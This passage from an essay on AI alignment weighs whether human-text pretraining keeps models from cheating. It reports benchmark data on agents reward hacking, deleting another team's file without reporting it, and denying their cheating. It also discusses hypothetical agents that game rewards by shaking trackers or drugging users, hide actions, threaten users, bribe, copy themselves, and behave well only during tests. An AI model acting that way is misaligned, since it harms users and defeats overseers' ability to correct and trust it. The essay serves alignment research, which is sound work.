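The formula gives the best possible solution, which real training may never reach. RL can only reward what the model tries. A cheat with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has roughly a 10% chance of turning up at all in 100,000 attempts, and if it never turns up, it is never reinforced. A cheat that starts at 10% will turn up about 10,000 times. This is the best mathematical reason to think that a decent starting character could last. But rewarding small cheats can make larger ones more likely, and then the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. What a model has read can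 also make a difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues' documents described cheats that the model might otherwise have been slow to find.

Some recent training uses very little of this penalty. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it trained by RL in 2025. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published the same year, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from where it began. These weights can't be plugged directly into the example above, because developers scale their rewards differently, and the leading American companies mostly keep their settings private. With no penalty, we are back to Mei and colleagues' result that, in simple choice problems, training eventually settles on whatever earns the most reward. The model's final behavior then depends on how long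 it trains, the range of things it tries and the quality of the reward.

Tice and colleagues cite some evidence that the effects of pretraining last. In research by Ji and others, language models tended to revert to the habits of pretraining when trained further. That is encouraging if the habits are good, but it could equally weaken later attempts to correct bad ones.

### Cheating in current models

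In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often current AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test covers 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

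Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of these models learned from human text, so human text does not by itself keep cheating low. Post-training is the most likely source of most of the gap, particularly between models from the same company, but the companies don't publish enough about pretraining or post-training to settle it. The results include no agent trained from scratch, so we can't tell whether Gemini 3.8 Flash would have cheated more or less without pretraining.

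The rates are also specific to one set of tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cheating in every capability evaluation the institute examined. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested on AISI's cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This susceptibility may come from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text in the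 same manner, though Vaid's experiments don't test that.

A model's cheating rate doesn't measure what it would do with more at stake. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating and high-stakes behavior are connected. They were connected in MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, but inoculation shows that they are not always. A low cheating rate may mean only that a developer has trained hard against the kinds of cheating that testers look for.

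In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that low risk was the best guess, but they attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. It assesses the strength of the company's evidence, so it doesn't show that the models have bad aims or measure what pretraining has contributed.

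The safety record of current models is weaker evidence of their values than it might seem. Anthropic's own argument begins with the claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company accepts that if this claim were false, many of its other claims would fail too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

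## What would follow if agents that learn from experience replaced language models?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns models trained first on human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that such models will lose their lead because good human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They expect the strongest agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, which started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

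### Steering by heart rate

Human raters usually judge an AI's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton say this stops an agent from finding any strategy that the raters don't appreciate. They would rather reward results. The score for a cake recipe, for example, would come from someone who ate the cake rather than an expert who read the recipe.

A general assistant needs a different reward for each request, and one proposal is to have a separate network calculate it. That network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and outputs a single number, which the agent learns to raise. If the user types "improve my fitness", the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses this feedback to change how it combines the measurements, so that raising the number better satisfies the user.

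Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a made-up one shows how their plan could work and how it could fail. Suppose the agent gets one point per thousand steps and one per hour of sleep, and loses half a point for each beat per minute of resting heart rate above 60. Byrnes suggests in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to sleep. The table compares those tricks with honest coaching. The last column assumes that the user has complained about the paint shaker and the system has cut the value of steps to a tenth.

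| What the agent does | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user well | 8,000 | 7.5 | 66 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Shakes the tracker | 40,000 | 6 | 72 | 40 | 4 |
| Drugs the user | 0 | 16 | 72 | 10 | 10 |

Because of the complaint, coaching earns more points than shaking the tracker, but drugging the user now earns the most. A designer could respond by counting no more than eight hours of sleep. Drugging would then earn 2 points, and coaching would earn the most.

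Byrnes accepts that this kind of repair works on today's agents. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the repair, because an agent that expects a complaint has a reason to hide its actions or stop the user from complaining. The user's satisfaction is also another measurement that the agent could raise with threats.

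In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system meant to support human well-being would notice people's distress if it made too many paperclips, and would then pursue a different mix of goals. He adds that he does not claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that adjusting the mix won't help if every available mix is dangerous, and he calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". Byrnes has not shown that every mix is dangerous, but Silver and Sutton's sketch lacks a needed reason to think that the system would find a safe one before the agent learned to manipulate the feedback.

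Developers could also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. That would give the agent less reason to seize control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton see a benefit in effective plans that people can't understand, while other DeepMind researchers, working on a safety technique called MONA, treat such plans as a danger.

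### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver has left DeepMind to build such agents at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe a system that will learn everything from basic movement to science through its own actions, with "No pre-training. No imitation." If the company succeeds, it will have an agent trained from scratch that is far more general than AlphaZero.

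Huang and Lin describe the company's goal as superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, but they don't explain how anyone would steer it. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested in the company, offers startups access to supercomputers and help with visas, but its announcement mentions no safety conditions. Silver does take the danger seriously in principle. According to Byrnes, he has endorsed the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

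Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts of power. Sutton and Javed object less to pretraining than Silver's investors do. In Sequoia's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that the big disagreement is over freezing a model's weights afterwards. He also wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience.

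An Ineffable agent would therefore lack the starting point that human data gives a language model, while an Oak Lab agent might keep it but would go on changing after its developers had tested it. Sutton observes that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it during post-training and then freeze it. He wants a mind that can keep itself coherent without being frozen, and calls this Oak Lab's biggest ambition.

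In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton suggests that people may be projecting their fear of outsiders onto AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Sutton himself predicts future agents' abilities from their algorithms, so he has little basis for objecting when others predict the agents' motives in the same way.

### The queue for ice cream

Byrnes argues that an agent can learn from watching people how to get what it wants without coming to care about them. An agent that sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that he wants some, that queuing gets it in a few minutes and that nobody minds. If the agent also likes ice cream, it may join the queue, but nothing it has seen makes it want Ahmed to get his or feel bad about pushing in front of him. Most people would feel somewhat inclined to do as the others do, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An agent trained from scratch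 would have only the reward its developers gave it.

Silver and Sutton mention dogs, which learn entirely from experience, though that experience includes people. Many dogs grow attached to their owners, so perhaps an agent raised among people would too. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years, and an inherited drive to bond with people would explain the attachment just as well.

Byrnes's own account of learning offers a better objection. A planning agent uses a learned estimate of what is good, and this estimate can differ from the reward. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. An agent that had gained from cooperation for years might come to value cooperation itself. Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to expect this, because he sees no reason for an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations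 to cooperate in the other 5%. The CoinRun agent did learn a goal that nobody had rewarded, but that goal was to run to the right. So accidents in learning make ruthlessness less certain than Byrnes suggests, but they don't give developers much reason to expect kindness.

### Imitation or search

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) extends the argument to language models. An AI that could run a company for years or invent a new science would be choosing actions that random choice would almost never produce. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, it could find those actions only by copying what skilled people do or by using consequentialist search to find actions that achieve its goals.

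Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly not ruthless because they imitate people, most of whom are not ruthless. Search doesn't imitate people, and he says it turns a rule like "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because an undetected lie also satisfies the objective. He is happy for programs to search ruthlessly for chess moves or chip designs, but he worries about agents with wider goals.

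Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will depend on search whether or not it is built from language models. If language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, he argues, they will never go far beyond human data, and a different kind of AI that relies on search will overtake them. If developers do take language models far beyond human data, they will have done it by adding powerful search. He expects the first outcome but thinks the danger is the same in both, because the protection that came from imitation would be gone.

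The claim about today's models is only partly right, because human writing also includes villains that models can imitate, and models trained on it differ widely in how often they cheat.

Both explanations can also apply to the same system. AlphaGo and current language models learned first from imitation and then from reward, so the question is how much each contributes. Byrnes needs to show that imitation stops mattering as the share of search grows, which is harder than showing that pure search is dangerous.

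### Mathematics in 2026

When Byrnes published the either-or argument in February 2026, he thought language models got their abilities almost entirely from imitation and could not go far beyond their training data. In June, Sutton went further, arguing that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and therefore can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

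Mathematics has since provided strong evidence to the contrary. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

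Sutton's claim about discovery is wrong, at least for mathematics. Byrnes can answer that his second branch has begun, since companies now train their models heavily by RL on problems with checkable answers. That may be true, but the companies haven't published enough about the training to show how much RL and pretraining each contributed.

If the second branch has begun, his argument also implies that models become more ruthless as RL makes them more capable. The public evidence doesn't show such a simple trend. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest public models and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. This is weak evidence, because a low rate may only reflect training against such tests, and the labs have stronger unreleased models.

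Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a proof checker can verify each step without any experiment or human judgement. Sutton similarly says in the Sequoia interview that a program for games or mathematics is given the effects of each move, whereas an agent in the world has to learn them. An AI that founds a company gets slower and less reliable feedback. The proofs show that models trained on human text can discover important things, but they don't yet show that such models could build a new science over decades without people.

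### A sealed box

Byrnes uses this larger task to answer a commenter on his article, who suggests that a language model trained further by RL might become a capable planner with human-like goals, because it was built on imitation. Byrnes asks the commenter to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world inside, running for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without new training data from outside, and Byrnes asks whether the models could do the same.

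Byrnes thinks current models could not do this. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe learns during that month, at least for subjects outside its training data. The commenter replies that this would be a failure to imitate people well and wouldn't prove that imitation has a limit. Perhaps adults who could remember only the last hour would still invent things by taking obsessive notes, and a model with a good external memory could do the same.

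If developers solve the problem by letting the models' weights change inside the box, the models will need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes says that keeping whatever seems right would let errors build up, so the models would have to select ideas by whether they achieve results. Over the centuries, that selection would shape more and more of the models' behavior, and the influence of pretraining would be "diluted away".

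Repeated learning could dilute a model's original values. If each round replaced 5% of what guides the model with something unrelated to those values, they would supply 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its guidance after 100 rounds. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the new material is unrelated to the original values. A model that cared about people could use those values when deciding which ideas to keep, and might reject a profitable plan because it was cruel, so the new material would reflect the old values.

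As the commenter points out, people pursue results without all becoming ruthless, because their social instincts affect what they pursue. But Byrnes thinks those instincts are innate, so every generation starts with them, whereas a language model's values are in the same weights that later training changes. Developers could try to renew those values with regular training on human examples, or penalize drift from the original model, but they would be under commercial pressure to weaken anything that slowed learning. Although the commenter was arguing the optimists' side, he or she expects that developers who built models able to fill the box would probably make them ruthless by accident.

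Dilution is therefore a serious risk, but not an inevitable result of adding search. Whether it occurs depends on whether the values from pretraining help determine what the model learns next, and no one has yet run a continuous-learning experiment on a capable model for long enough to find out.

### Rolling back the weights

In 2023, Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to say that their essay would not apply if the most powerful future AI were trained very differently from language models. Belrose replied that her case depended on developers' direct access to the network, not on language models. That access lets developers inspect and change the weights, return to an earlier version, and repeat a test as often as they like.

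All of that would be possible with a from-scratch agent, because its weights would also be numbers in a computer. But Byrnes notes that Pope and Belrose rely on resetting an AI's memory between tests, while an agent that learns continuously changes whenever it does anything. If it passes a safety test and then reads a newspaper, the test result applies to an earlier version. Developers could save the agent's weights every hour and test frozen copies, which answers part of his objection. They would still have to know what to test for and notice a problem in time to restore an earlier copy.

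Direct access is also more useful when developers understand what they find. Researchers could raise the Llama model's honesty score because they had found a pattern of activity associated with honesty. An agent that had never learned from people might have no similar pattern, or might represent its partners only as obstacles and sources of reward. Belrose is right that her tools don't require a language model, but they would probably work less well without one.

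In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell suggests that developers could test such agents by raising brain-like ones in simulated worlds with little technology, where the agents would learn nothing about computers and have no reason to suspect a simulation. Developers would observe how the agents treated one another, keep the designs that produced the most altruistic ones and repeat the process. They would aim for agents that want to help others achieve their goals, or at least to keep others' options open.

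A language model that has read about AI safety tests may recognise one and behave well until it is over. Agents that have never heard of computers have no such reason to pretend. Developers could give them chances to betray a weaker neighbour without being caught, which would distinguish kindness from fear of punishment better than ordinary observation does.

Once the agent leaves the simulation, it has to learn about the real world to be useful, including about computers and the people who made it, and that may change how it behaves. Agents that were kind to simulated neighbours might not be kind to people. Sutton says in the Sequoia interview that any simulation of the world is "microscopic", and an agent that learned continuously would keep meeting situations its designers had left out. Cannell's plan could reveal bad designs cheaply, but passing its tests would be much weaker evidence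 that a design was safe.

### What the agent would not have read

An agent trained from scratch would not start with human vices or stories about AI turning against its makers. That could be an advantage, since Tice and colleagues' small model behaved better when its training data left out most human writing about AI. If an agent that doesn't learn by imitation read such stories later, Byrnes's queue example suggests that it would learn what a rogue AI might do without becoming inclined to act like one.

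But an agent can find harmful strategies without having read any stories, as the CoastRunners agent did. Byrnes imagines a more capable agent whose reward depends on a user's mark in a Spanish exam five years later. It could copy itself, earn or steal money, pay for research into language teaching and bribe the examiner. Each step would help raise the mark, and money and copies would also help with almost any other long-term goal.

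Developers would also lose the ability to read much of the agent's reasoning. Language models often write out their reasoning in human language, but Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect self-taught agents to find more efficient ones. Anthropic's case that its current models pose a low risk starts from the claim that they reason poorly unless they write their reasoning down, and nobody could make that argument for an agent that had never reasoned in a human language.

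These losses look larger than the gains. Developers can reduce a language model's exposure to stories about rogue AI by filtering its training text or adding better examples, as Tice and colleagues did, without losing what the model has learned about people. The builders of a from-scratch agent would have to supply that knowledge some other way, and would still have to make the agent care about it. Byrnes is looking for a reward that would produce a compassionate agent. He thinks one probably exists, but he hasn't found it.
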